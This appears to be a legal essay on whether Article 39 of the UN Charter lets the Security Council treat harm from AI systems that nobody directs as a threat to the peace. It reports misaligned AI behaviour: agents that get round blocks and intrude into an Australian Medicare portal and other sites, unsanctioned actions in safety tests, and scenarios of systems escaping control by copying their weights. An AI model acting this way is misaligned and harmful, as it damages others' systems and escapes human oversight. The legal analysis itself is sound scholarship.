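# Must a Threat to International Peace Be Someone's Conduct? Article 39 of the UN Charter and AI Systems That Nobody Directs

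## What does Article 39 do, and why does an AI system that nobody directs raise a problem?

Article 39 of the United Nations Charter is the rule under which the UN Security Council finds that a threat to international peace exists. This finding is called a determination. In the Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, the member states gave the Council primary responsibility for keeping the peace. Unlike most UN bodies, which can only make recommendations, the Council can order every member state to cut off trade with a country, and it can authorise the use of force. It must generally make a determination under Article 39 before it does either.

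The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, lists the situations in which the Council has made determinations: wars between states, internal conflicts with effects in the region, and more general dangers such as terrorism. AI systems could create a different kind of situation. Suppose a system does serious damage in several countries, although its developer, its users and every government concerned wanted it not to. It is unclear whether the Council could call this a threat to the peace, or whether a threat must be something that a state, or at least a person, does.

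### From a finding to an order

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the General Assembly, where all member states sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on procedure needs votes from any nine members. Every other decision, including a determination under Article 39, needs nine votes that include the "concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not defeat a decision, although the word "concurring" might suggest that it does. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* gives the example of resolution 2504 of 2020, which the Council adopted with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining.

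Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only when the Council is dealing with the peaceful settlement of disputes. No such rule covers determinations under Article 39, so a permanent member can veto one that concerns events on its own territory. This matters a good deal for AI because the United States and China both hold a veto. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts on a body that the General Assembly set up, finds that companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

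Chapter VII of the Charter (Articles 39 to 51) sets out the steps the Security Council follows. The Council first determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", and may then recommend a course of action or decide on measures. A threat is the earliest of the three, since the Council can find one before any fighting starts.

Before deciding on measures, the Council can use Article 40 to call on "the parties concerned" to take provisional steps that keep the situation from getting worse, typically a ceasefire, a withdrawal of troops or access for humanitarian aid. Article 41 covers measures that don't involve armed force. Its examples are dated (breaking off trade, diplomatic relations, and rail, postal, telegraphic and radio links), but the list is not exhaustive and the Council has used the article widely. The United Nations guide mentions arms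 embargoes, travel bans and financial restrictions, which can apply to states, groups or individuals. It also mentions the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda and a fund to compensate for the damage of an invasion.

Under Article 42, the Council may use force if it considers that measures under Article 41 would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, so it need not try sanctions first. The United Nations has no army. Article 43 provides for agreements by which states would make troops available to the Council, but no state ever concluded one. The Council therefore authorises peacekeepers, coalitions or regional organisations to act, and no state has to send soldiers.

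The sequence can bind members because they agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 48 affirms that duty and lets the Council place it on only some members. Members have no such duty when the Council "recommends" a measure rather than "decides" on it.

### What a determination changes

Besides allowing the Council to order binding measures, a determination weakens a government's defence that a matter is domestic. Article 2(7) bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. A country's rules on licensing software companies, or on who may run a data centre, would ordinarily look like such matters. But the same paragraph makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The exception covers only those measures, so the bar would still apply if the Council followed a determination only with recommendations.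 Once the Council orders enforcement measures, a government cannot refuse them on the ground that its AI industry is a domestic matter.

Under Article 39, the Security Council determines whether a threat exists, not whether anyone is guilty. The measures that follow serve "to maintain or restore international peace and security"; punishment is not among their stated aims. Whether a state has broken the law is a separate question that depends partly on attribution, the legal rule by which an act counts as the act of a state. Article 40 also suggests that the Council can act without deciding guilt, because provisional measures are "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned". For example, the Council can tell two armies to stop firing without finding out who fired first. The Article 40 clause covers only provisional measures, however, so it is only a hint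 about determinations.

A better hint comes from what the United Nations guide calls "potential or generic threats", which include the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the illicit trade in small arms. The Council can point to this kind of danger without first naming a culprit. But people still do the smuggling, so these examples show only that the Council need not identify an actor, not that a threat can exist without one.

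### What it means that nobody directs a system

Most of these systems are AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or another computer's command line. Their developers train a model on large amounts of data and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will do.

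The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence, calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. In the cases that matter here, the system pursues ends that neither its developer nor its user intended. This can happen in ordinary ways. In one experiment that the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong lesson from its training. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct, because the people training them rewarded an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted. None of this requires the system to be conscious or bear anyone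 ill will. The report defines the relevant capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects.

The report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It sets aside the slower process in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer steer events. For loss of control to occur, a system would need the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time.

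Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. An engineer may still be able to switch off a misaligned system. Control can also fail without misalignment, because someone instructs a system to evade oversight or because people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the second possibility. In both cases, the Council would be able to identify a person whose conduct created the danger. The legal difficulty is greatest when misalignment explains the harm and there is no such person.

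The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of agents violating them is accumulating. It warned that agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". UN News' *‘The science is here’* records that the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said at the launch that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm from AI, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The Council already knows the problem of malicious users, but the issue here is harm that AI causes on its own.

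### The claim that somebody must be behind it

The term "actor requirement" here means the claim that a threat to the peace must be somebody's conduct. The claim comes in three forms, which differ greatly in what they exclude.

The strict form of the requirement demands that a state be behind the threat. An AI system's act would then count only if the law treated it as the act of a state, or if a state's own behaviour in the matter were the real threat. The middle form also accepts organised armed groups, such as an insurgent army or a terrorist organisation, but not a company whose software got out of control. The weak form accepts any human being, including a lone hacker or a company's staff, and excludes only events that are nobody's doing, such as an earthquake.

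People build every AI system and switch it on, so if that conduct were enough, the weak form would exclude no AI system. To exclude any, the weak form must require human conduct that is itself the danger, such as an order to attack or perhaps gross carelessness, and not just an earlier cause of it. Exactly where to draw that line is open to argument.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* gives a reason to take seriously the view that a threat must be someone's conduct. According to the study, the Council's designers had in mind "identifiable actors, attributable conduct" and threats that the members would recognise as such. This describes what the Council is used to dealing with, but it does not show that the Charter legally requires an actor. The study also lists what AI means for Article 39 determinations among the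 matters that "remain underdeveloped".

### Three cases

It helps to have definite situations in view, because "an AI system that nobody directs" covers several.

In the first case, that of a hosted system, an AI system runs on its developer's own machines and does harm abroad that nobody ordered. The system is misaligned, but control is not lost for good, because the developer can shut it down after noticing the harm and the state where the machines are located can send inspectors. Something close to this has happened. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents it was testing had probably broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, the month before. How far such an incident is an international matter depends on where the victims are and how much damage they suffer.

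The second case is an escaped system, which runs on machines that no responsible person or company controls. It might have copied itself to computers it had broken into, or to servers rented under a false name. To escape and keep running, a system would have to move its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new hardware, maintain access to computing power and survive attempts to remove it. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. But in at least one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights. The report concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

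That conclusion predates the incidents of the summer, so one should not rely on it too heavily. By July the United Nations panel had described models that found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, the sort of skill a system would need to escape. Still, in August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described the evidence as concerning particular component capabilities, not as showing that current systems can cause full loss of control. On these assessments the escaped system is a hypothetical case, though much less far-fetched than it was a few years ago.

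In the third case, no particular system is to blame and no harm has yet occurred, but people qualified to judge think that a certain class of systems is likely to escape control. The Council heard such warnings on 23 September 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), but a briefing binds nobody. According to the United Nations panel, governments need evidence before they make weighty decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make them.

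### Two separate doubts

The first of two questions about Article 39 is whether the Council can properly call any of these things a threat to the peace when no state, no armed group and perhaps no human being is carrying out the threatening act. The answer depends on which form of the actor requirement, if any, the Charter contains.

The other doubt, which would remain even if the Charter contained no such requirement, is whether the Council's usual measures could work against an AI system that nobody directs. Those measures depend on changing what somebody does. A general obeys a ceasefire or can no longer buy weapons for his army, a minister cannot travel, and a government loses its export earnings. An escaped AI system has no seat at the United Nations and no diplomats to recall. Nobody can serve a resolution on it, and there is no reason to expect it to comply with one. Article 40 lets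 the Council call on "the parties concerned", but it is unclear who they would be.

Either of the two doubts can arise without the other. With a hosted system, the Council could address the developer and the state with authority over it, but there would be a dispute about whether an accident inside a company falls under Article 39. With a class of systems that might one day escape, the Council could address many companies and governments, but no event has yet occurred. With an escaped system, the danger may be obvious even though no order can reach the system causing it.

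## Do the Charter's words require a state or group behind the threat?

Article 39 does not specify who or what must be behind a threat to the peace. Other articles of the United Nations Charter are written on the assumption that the Security Council will be acting against a state, and the governments that negotiated the Charter in 1945 were thinking mainly of aggressors because they had just been at war with several. The rest of the Charter and its history therefore give some support to an actor requirement, but the phrase "threat to the peace" gives very little.

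### Three grounds for acting

The Council has the same powers to respond to an act of aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to the peace, but only aggression clearly requires a state. The Charter doesn't define aggression, but in 1974 the General Assembly adopted a definition to guide the Council. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* covers the use of armed force "by a State" against the sovereignty, territory or independence of another, and gives examples such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. Attacks by armed bands count only if a state sent the bands or was substantially involved in sending them. This clause was one of the hardest to agree on. According to the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, a later note on the drafting, the negotiators settled it by narrowing earlier proposals, which had also covered organising and supporting such bands. A government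 whose only fault was to leave a careless AI company alone would be even further from committing aggression than one that organised or supported armed bands.

The Assembly's list of examples is open, since the Council may decide that other acts also amount to aggression. But this doesn't help much with an AI system that nobody directs, because the definition itself covers only acts by states. The definition is only guidance, and it expressly leaves the scope of the Charter unchanged. Even so, the Council would have no reason to stretch the word "aggression" to cover such a system, because finding a threat to the peace would give it the same powers.

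The Charter does not specify who or what must cause a breach of the peace, although the Council has found such breaches only in wars. Wilson, in *Collective Security, 'Threats to the Peace', and the Ebola Outbreak*, lists North Korea's invasion of the South (resolution 82 of 1950), Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands (502 of 1982), the Iran–Iraq War (598 of 1987) and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait (660 of 1990). He classes all four as conflicts between states. The Korean case fits less neatly, because the Council had not recognised North Korea as a state, and a strict lawyer could have argued that there was no breach of *international* peace. Despite North Korea's legal status, the Council condemned the attack as a breach and, as McDougal and Gardner relate in *The Veto and the Charter*, called on members to help repel it. Four cases are too few, however, to fix the meaning of "breach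 of the peace".

Wilson points out that the Council seldom uses either of these labels and relies on "threat to the peace" instead. In ordinary English, a threat can be a declaration that one intends to do harm, which somebody has to make, or simply a danger, as a swollen river is to a town. The Charter uses both meanings. Article 2(4) obliges members to refrain from "the threat or use of force", and a threat of that kind has to come from a government. In Article 39, the word is followed by what is in danger, the peace, so the second meaning fits better.

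On Wilson's reading, the Council can find a threat to the peace without an armed attack, a military threat, or even a dispute or conflict between or within states. He is writing about the kind of danger that qualifies, not who must cause it, but his reading implies that a threat doesn't require opposing sides.

### The argument from the Council's targets

The case for an actor requirement looks stronger when it is based on what the Council does after a determination. Article 40 lets the Council call on "the parties concerned". Article 2(5) forbids members to assist any state "against which" the United Nations is taking preventive or enforcement action, and Article 5 allows the General Assembly, on the Council's recommendation, to suspend a member that is the object of such action. Under Article 50, when the Council takes measures "against any state", other states that suffer economically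 can consult it about a solution. These provisions imply that the measures have a target, and most of them imply that the target is a state. Since the purpose of a determination is to allow measures, it arguably must concern somebody against whom the Council could take them.

The history also supports requiring a state or group behind the threat. Under the Covenant of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, members undertook to protect one another against "external aggression", and Wilson notes that the Covenant did not expressly mention other kinds of threat. Early writers on collective security described it as an agreement to treat an attack on one state as an attack on all. The Charter also reflects this concern with aggression by states. Article 53 makes special provision for a "renewal of aggressive policy" by the enemy states of the Second World War. If collective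 security is a way for states to enforce their rights jointly, someone must be violating those rights.

But all this shows only what the drafters expected, not what they required. Article 40 describes a step that the Council "may" take, and an optional step cannot be a condition for using the power it belongs to. Article 50 begins with the word "if", and like Articles 2(5) and 5, it applies only when the Council acts against a state. None of the three applies when the Council freezes an individual's assets or puts an arms embargo on a rebel group, as it already does.

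Those sanctions refute the strict form of the actor requirement, under which a state must be behind every threat, but not the middle form, which also accepts organised armed groups. Someone who holds the middle form can agree that the target need not be a state and still insist on a target that can receive demands and change its behaviour, as a rebel group can. The answer to that argument has to come from elsewhere in the Charter's text.

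### The argument from "situations"

Article 1(1), which sets out the purpose for which the Council has its powers, refers to the "prevention and removal" of threats but the "suppression" of aggression and other breaches. The difference suggests that a threat need not be someone's conduct, because suppressing an act means stopping somebody from doing it, while a danger can be prevented or removed even when there is nobody to stop. This wording doesn't settle the question on its own, since drafters often vary their words for style.

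Article 34 is stronger evidence that a threat need not have a state or group behind it. It allows the Council to investigate "any dispute, or any situation" that might lead to international friction, to find out whether it is likely to endanger peace. A dispute must have parties, but a situation may have none, and the Charter would not need both words if they meant the same thing. The word "situation" also appears in Chapter VII, where Article 40 provides for provisional measures to prevent "an aggravation of the situation". Article 99 allows the United Nations Secretary-General to bring to the Council "any matter" that in his opinion may threaten international peace.

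Article 34's broad language arguably carries over to the Council's binding powers, even though the article belongs to Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. It would be odd if the Council could investigate a danger with no state or group behind it, and conclude that it was likely to endanger peace, but lost the power to deal with it once it became an actual threat. If the drafters had wanted the Council's powers to shrink as a danger grew, one would expect them to have said so in the Charter.

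Article 14 offers a better textual argument for requiring a state or group behind the threat. It lets the General Assembly recommend measures for "any situation, regardless of origin", that is likely to harm friendly relations among nations. The drafters did not use that phrase in Article 39, which could suggest that origin matters there. But this is an argument from silence, and Article 39 contains no requirement about origin for the phrase to cancel.

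### What the drafters left open

At the 1945 San Francisco conference that negotiated the Charter, a committee on enforcement considered whether to tell the Council more precisely when to act. The United Nations Conference on International Organization's *Summary Report of Ninth meeting of Committee III/3* (1945) covers the committee's 18 May discussion of how to designate aggression. Bolivia and the Philippines had proposed amendments, and Bolivia moved that the Council should intervene immediately in any of the circumstances Bolivia had listed.

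The Charter contains no such list and defines none of the three terms. The committee's rapporteur, the French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour, reported that it had chosen to leave the decision on all three to the Council. This is good evidence that the drafters wanted the Council to have room for judgement, but much weaker evidence on whether a threat needs a state or group behind it. The delegates were arguing about how to recognise an aggressor, so they had no occasion to ask whether a threat could exist without one, and we can't infer their answer from their refusal to define "threat".

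Lawyers disagree about how much weight the drafters' intentions deserve. In his 1946 article *Limitations on the Functions of the United Nations*, the Austrian legal theorist Kelsen was reluctant to let the drafters' probable intention override the text. He thought, for example, that they had probably not meant Article 2(7) to free members to use force in domestic disputes, but he found nothing in the text to exclude that reading. Article 39, read the same way, does not require an actor behind the threat.

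In his 1950 treatise on the law of the United Nations, Kelsen concluded that the Council could enforce a decision it considered just even if the decision did not conform with existing law. Article 1(1) gives some support to this, because it applies the words "in conformity with the principles of justice and international law" to the peaceful settlement of disputes and not to collective measures. If the Council can use enforcement measures where nobody has broken the law, it need not find a wrongdoer, but it may still need to find an actor. A government that masses troops on its own side of a border may be acting lawfully, yet the danger to peace still comes from its conduct. Kelsen's view therefore doesn't settle whether a threat must be someone's conduct.

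Kelsen also found an obstacle in Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in domestic matters, that advocates of a broad Article 39 tend to overlook. In his view, the article's exception for enforcement measures covers neither recommendations nor the determination that a threat exists. The governments sponsoring the conference had proposed to exempt everything in what became Chapter VII, but an Australian motion replaced this with "enforcement measures" in order to exclude recommendations. On Kelsen's reading, a government could object if the Security Council determined that an accident at an AI company on its territory was a threat to the peace but took no enforcement measures. Since the Charter gives no organ the power to decide what is domestic, Kelsen also thought it could be read as leaving that decision to the state concerned.

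The objection would matter less in practice than on paper. The Council must make a determination before it can impose enforcement measures, so a rule barring the determination would also block the measures that the exception allows. Kelsen himself denied that any matter is domestic by nature. In his view, a matter is domestic only if international law does not regulate it, and states can bring any matter under international law by making a treaty about it.

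### Is a threat whatever the Council calls one?

If the drafters left the decision to the Council, one could argue that a threat to the peace is anything the Council says it is. John Foster Dulles, who had been in the American delegation at San Francisco, later called the Council a law unto itself. On this view the actor requirement is pointless, because the Council's determinations don't have to meet any legal standard.

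Article 39's wording is hard to reconcile with the view that a threat is whatever the Council says it is. The Council is to determine the "existence" of a threat, which implies that it can be right or wrong. Article 39 also uses the word "shall". Đipalo (2018), in *The Security Council's Non-Determination of a Threat to the Peace*, relies on that word to argue that the Council broke international law when it did not determine that the situation in Iraq in 2014 was a threat. A body with five vetoes may not have such a duty. But if it does, a threat must have some meaning apart from the Council's vote, because otherwise the Council could never be wrong not to find one.

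Wilson's view is closer to how lawyers usually treat the matter. He regards Article 39 determinations as essentially political, with relatively little legal regulation, and thinks that one would exceed the Council's powers only in extreme cases.

### What courts have made of the Council's discretion

The fullest judicial treatment comes from the criminal case against Duško Tadić, the first person to stand trial before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Tadić argued that the Council had no power to create the court. The appeal judges rejected this argument in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), but not on the ground that the Council's powers are unlimited.

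The judges held that the Security Council has very wide discretion under Article 39, but that this discretion has limits because a treaty created the Council and gave it specific powers. Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the Purposes and Principles of the United Nations. The judges thought an act of aggression is more suitable for a legal determination than a threat to the peace, which is "more of a political concept". But a finding of a threat must stay, "at the very least", within those Purposes and Principles.

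The judges did not say what else might limit it, because they did not need to. Fighting in the former Yugoslavia had begun long before the Council created the tribunal, and by the time of the appeal Tadić no longer disputed that there was a threat. Their remarks about limits therefore did not decide the case. They also had no reason to consider a threat without an actor, because the war had armies and militias on every side.

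Two passages in the decision nevertheless bear on the point, and they support different answers. In describing the Council's measures, the ICTY judges called them coercive towards "the culprit State or entity". Supporters of an actor requirement can cite this, although "entity" is not limited to states and the sentence is about measures, not about what makes something a threat. In the other passage, the judges found that a threat to the peace may include internal armed conflicts "as one of its species", which implies that there are others. They based this finding on the Council's practice in places such as the Congo, Liberia and Somalia, and on UN members' general acceptance of that practice.

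That method matters more for AI than the result does. If later practice could extend the term from wars between states to wars inside them, the drafters' 1945 idea of an aggressor cannot settle what the term means today. Practice could extend it again, perhaps to disease, but only if states generally accept that practice.

The appeal judges also had to explain why they could examine the Council's decision, which the trial judges had refused to do, partly because they considered the question political. On appeal, the ICTY held that a criminal tribunal cannot review the Council's acts as its main business, but must check them when an accused person disputes its right to try him, because it has to settle that dispute to decide the case. Even then, the Council's wide discretion leaves little to check beyond a manifest contradiction with the Charter's Purposes and Principles.

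The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, has done much the same. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was refusing to leave, it stated that it had no powers of judicial review or appeal over decisions of United Nations organs. As the ICTY judges observed, it still considered the objections to the resolutions, because it could not work out the resolutions' legal consequences otherwise. It rejected the objections and found the resolutions valid.

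The Lockerbie cases came closer to a test. In March 1992 Libya went to the Court to resist British and American pressure to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner, relying on a treaty that it said allowed it to try them itself. Three days after the hearings on Libya's request for urgent protection, the Council adopted resolution 748, which found that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by concrete actions was a threat to the peace and imposed sanctions. The Court refused the request in April, reasoning that members must carry out the Council's decisions and that this duty appeared to prevail over the treaty, but it did not decide the resolution's final legal effect. In 1998 it rejected the argument that the Council's resolutions prevented it from hearing Libya's claims. The Court might then have ruled on the Council's determination, but the parties dropped the cases in 2003.

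So the Court has not claimed a general power to review determinations, but it has not ruled out examining one when a case requires it. An AI company could not start such a case, because only states can be parties before the Court. A state could, if it had a dispute that depended on the resolution with another state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. It might also refuse to comply. Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and a government that thought a determination baseless could argue that these words release it from a decision the Charter does not authorize. The prospect of such refusals probably restrains the Council more than the prospect of a judgment.

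### Would Article 39 have any limit left?

The practical reason for requiring an actor is the worry that Article 39 would otherwise cover everything. If a threat needs no state or group behind it, a drought or a banking crisis might qualify, and the fifteen members of the Security Council could then give all other states binding orders on agriculture or finance. The worry is reasonable, since courts offer little protection against such orders and the veto protects only five states.

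An actor requirement is a poor remedy for this problem, however. The weak form, which accepts any human conduct, would let in the banking crisis if reckless bankers had caused it. The strict form would exclude the crisis, but it would also exclude terrorist groups, with which the Council deals regularly. No form of the requirement depends on how serious a danger is, or on whether it endangers peace rather than prosperity or health. The requirement is fairly easy to apply, though. One can usually tell whether an armed group is behind an attack, while lawyers could argue for years about whether a danger is grave enough. Anyone who gives up the requirement should therefore replace it with some other limit.

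Peace could be defined most narrowly as the absence of armed force between states. Something would then be a threat only if it could plausibly lead states to fight. The end of Article 1(1) fits this reading, as it refers to situations that "might lead to a breach of the peace". So does the older idea of security that Sergeev and Lee describe in *From State Security to Human Security*, which centres on territory and the ban on using force. Under this definition, the threat must be one that could lead states to fight, but no state or group has to be behind it. Suppose an AI system that nobody directs disables one country's early-warning radars, and the government blames a neighbour and mobilises. The two states might then go to war over what the system did.

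So narrow a limit conflicts with the Council's long practice of treating civil wars as threats, which the ICTY judges accepted as settled. One can widen the test to cover anything that may cause or worsen an armed conflict, whether between states or inside one, but its reach then depends heavily on how long a chain of causes one allows. Wilson points to a connection between low economic development and political instability. If that connection were enough, almost any economic shock in a poor country would qualify, and the limit would exclude very little. The test would therefore have to require a fairly direct path to fighting.

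Another possibility is to drop the link to fighting and look at the harm itself. Sergeev and Lee argue that the Council's practice is moving towards "human security", which means protecting people from a wider set of dangers, including grave human rights violations and public health emergencies. They may be right about the trend, but human security is close to useless as a limit on what counts as a threat, because nearly every serious problem endangers people.

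A tighter test would require cross-border violence, meaning deaths or physical destruction in more than one state, on a scale comparable to an armed attack, whatever the source. That would exclude the banking crisis and most software failures. But it could also cover a large earthquake that kills people on both sides of a border, which hardly anyone thinks the Council should handle under Chapter VII. Excluding the earthquake because it is not "violence" would bring the actor requirement back through the definition of a word. A better reason to exclude it is that Article 1(1) refers to preventing and removing threats, and no order to any government can prevent an earthquake. An AI system runs on computers that need electricity and stand on some state's territory, so governments could at least try to prevent or remove the threat it poses.

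## When does an AI system's act count as a state's act, and does Article 39 need that?

A state is not responsible for what an AI system does merely because the system runs on computers in its territory. International law holds a state responsible only for its own conduct, and the rules of attribution determine whose behaviour counts as the state's. Under those rules, an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 was not an act of the United States. That restricts how Australia could lawfully have responded, but it doesn't restrict the Security Council in the same way, because a determination under Article 39 holds nobody responsible.

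### Whose conduct is a state's conduct

The usual starting point is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on most of them as a statement of the law that binds every state. Under Articles 1 and 2, a state is responsible when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

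Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as ministries, courts, police and armed forces, at every level of government. Article 5 adds people and bodies outside the government that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison, but only for what they do in that capacity. Under Article 7, both groups still act for the state when they disobey instructions, as when a soldier on duty ignores his orders.

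Under Article 8, private people's conduct counts as a state's act if they are in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own, which requires more than expressing approval. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the International Court of Justice could not establish that Iran had sent them. But Iran's leaders approved the seizure and decided to keep the hostages, and in 1980 the Court held that this had turned the continuing occupation into an act of Iran.

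None of these articles mentions machines, and Article 8 refers to "a person or group of persons", which an AI system is not. Lawyers generally avoid the problem by treating the system as a tool and looking at the people who use it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues, for instance, that Article 4 is the right rule when a military cyber command deploys an autonomous system. The command is a state organ, so it doesn't matter who or what carried out the action.

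The same reasoning would apply to a government's safety tests. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test sessions at the AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. One was an agent's attempt to tamper with a real open-source software project. If the attempt had damaged another state's systems, Britain could hardly have escaped responsibility by saying that the agent had ignored its instructions. A private company in Britain could have run the same test without making Britain responsible for the result.

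### How much control is enough

Most AI companies could come under these rules only through Article 8, so the meaning of "control" matters a great deal. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the Court to hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians. The Court required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* recounts that even selecting targets and planning an operation as a whole did not meet this test. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, such as arming the contras.

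The Court kept to this test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). Bosnian Serb forces, which relied heavily on Serbia for money and supplies, had murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The Yugoslavia tribunal had proposed a looser test, under which "overall control" of an organised armed group is enough, but the Court rejected it for state responsibility. It required proof that Serbia had given instructions for, or exercised effective control over, each operation in which the killings occurred, and found none. It still held that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the killers, should have known of the serious risk and did nothing.

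By this standard, a government could fund a laboratory, buy most of what it produces and lend it classified data without controlling the particular run in which an agent escaped. If the agent has escaped its developer's control, it is hard to see how the state could have controlled it through the developer. Similarly, Reed (2026) argues in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that domestic regulation assumes people control the technology they use and can therefore answer for it, an assumption that can fail when AI acts autonomously.

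Showing that the state gave instructions doesn't help much either. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that a state which gives lawful instructions to private persons doesn't generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If a government hired a company to test the government's networks and the company's agent strayed into a foreign ministry's computers, the government would therefore probably not be responsible. It probably would be responsible if its own engineers had run the test.

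Article 8 gives governments an incentive not to control AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar perverse incentive that the legal scholar Noam Kolt identified in the law of agency, which governs when one person answers for another's acts. An operator's liability for an AI agent depends on how much control the operator exercises, so the operator could avoid liability by failing to control the agent.

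### The Medicare portal

At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York, Anthony Albanese said the June incident began when OpenAI's research team used an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. The agent was repeatedly blocked but found a way around the blocks. It gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to the server. Albanese knew of no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal information. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that "our models took actions we did not intend".

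OpenAI is a private company, so Article 4 doesn't make the agent's conduct an act of the United States. Article 5 would apply only if an American law gave the company governmental authority and the agent was exercising it. Looking up another country's health spending isn't an exercise of governmental authority, and the fact that OpenAI also sells software to government agencies doesn't alone make it one.

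Under Article 8, Australia would have to show that American officials ordered the research or controlled the operation. According to Albanese, the task came from OpenAI's researchers. There is no public evidence that any official was involved.

That leaves adoption under Article 11. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that President Trump used his speech at the United Nations that week to attack calls to slow down AI. But a government can oppose regulating an industry without adopting what one of that industry's products did. The United States also had reason to object to this kind of behaviour, since AI agents had got into several of its official websites, including its securities regulator's.

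Besides proving attribution, Australia would have had to show that the United States had breached an obligation. States disagree about whether unauthorised access alone violates another state's sovereignty. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, France and the African Union hold that it does, whatever the effects. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of cyber law by legal experts, takes a contrary position. Even the African Union's strict rule concerns access "by a State", so Australia would still have had to prove attribution under it.

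### What the United States knew, and when

A state can also be responsible for failing to act against harm that somebody else causes from its territory. The leading case on this duty of due diligence is *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because the minelaying could not have happened without Albania's knowledge and Albania had given the ships no warning. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. But the Court refused to presume knowledge merely from a state's control over its territory.

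The dates of the Medicare incident therefore matter. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, American time. OpenAI says it discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later (Stone 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the discovery came from a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message the following day.

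No public evidence shows that American officials knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did. If they didn't, they could not have stopped the agent in June or warned Australia, so the *Corfu Channel* duty did not arise then, even if the agent ran on machines in the United States. It could have arisen later if officials learned of the access in August and kept it from Australia, but nothing published suggests they did. Albanese directed his public complaint at OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says* reports that he declined to say whether he had raised the matter with Trump when they met.

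A stricter version of due diligence takes into account what a state ought to have known, or requires it to have suitable laws and supervision in place before anything goes wrong. International courts have applied something like this to cross-border pollution. It is less settled for computer networks, where a United Nations group of government experts listed a similar rule in 2015 among voluntary norms. Many lawyers who accept a binding duty limit it to serious harm, and access to a portal of mostly public statistics would probably not qualify.

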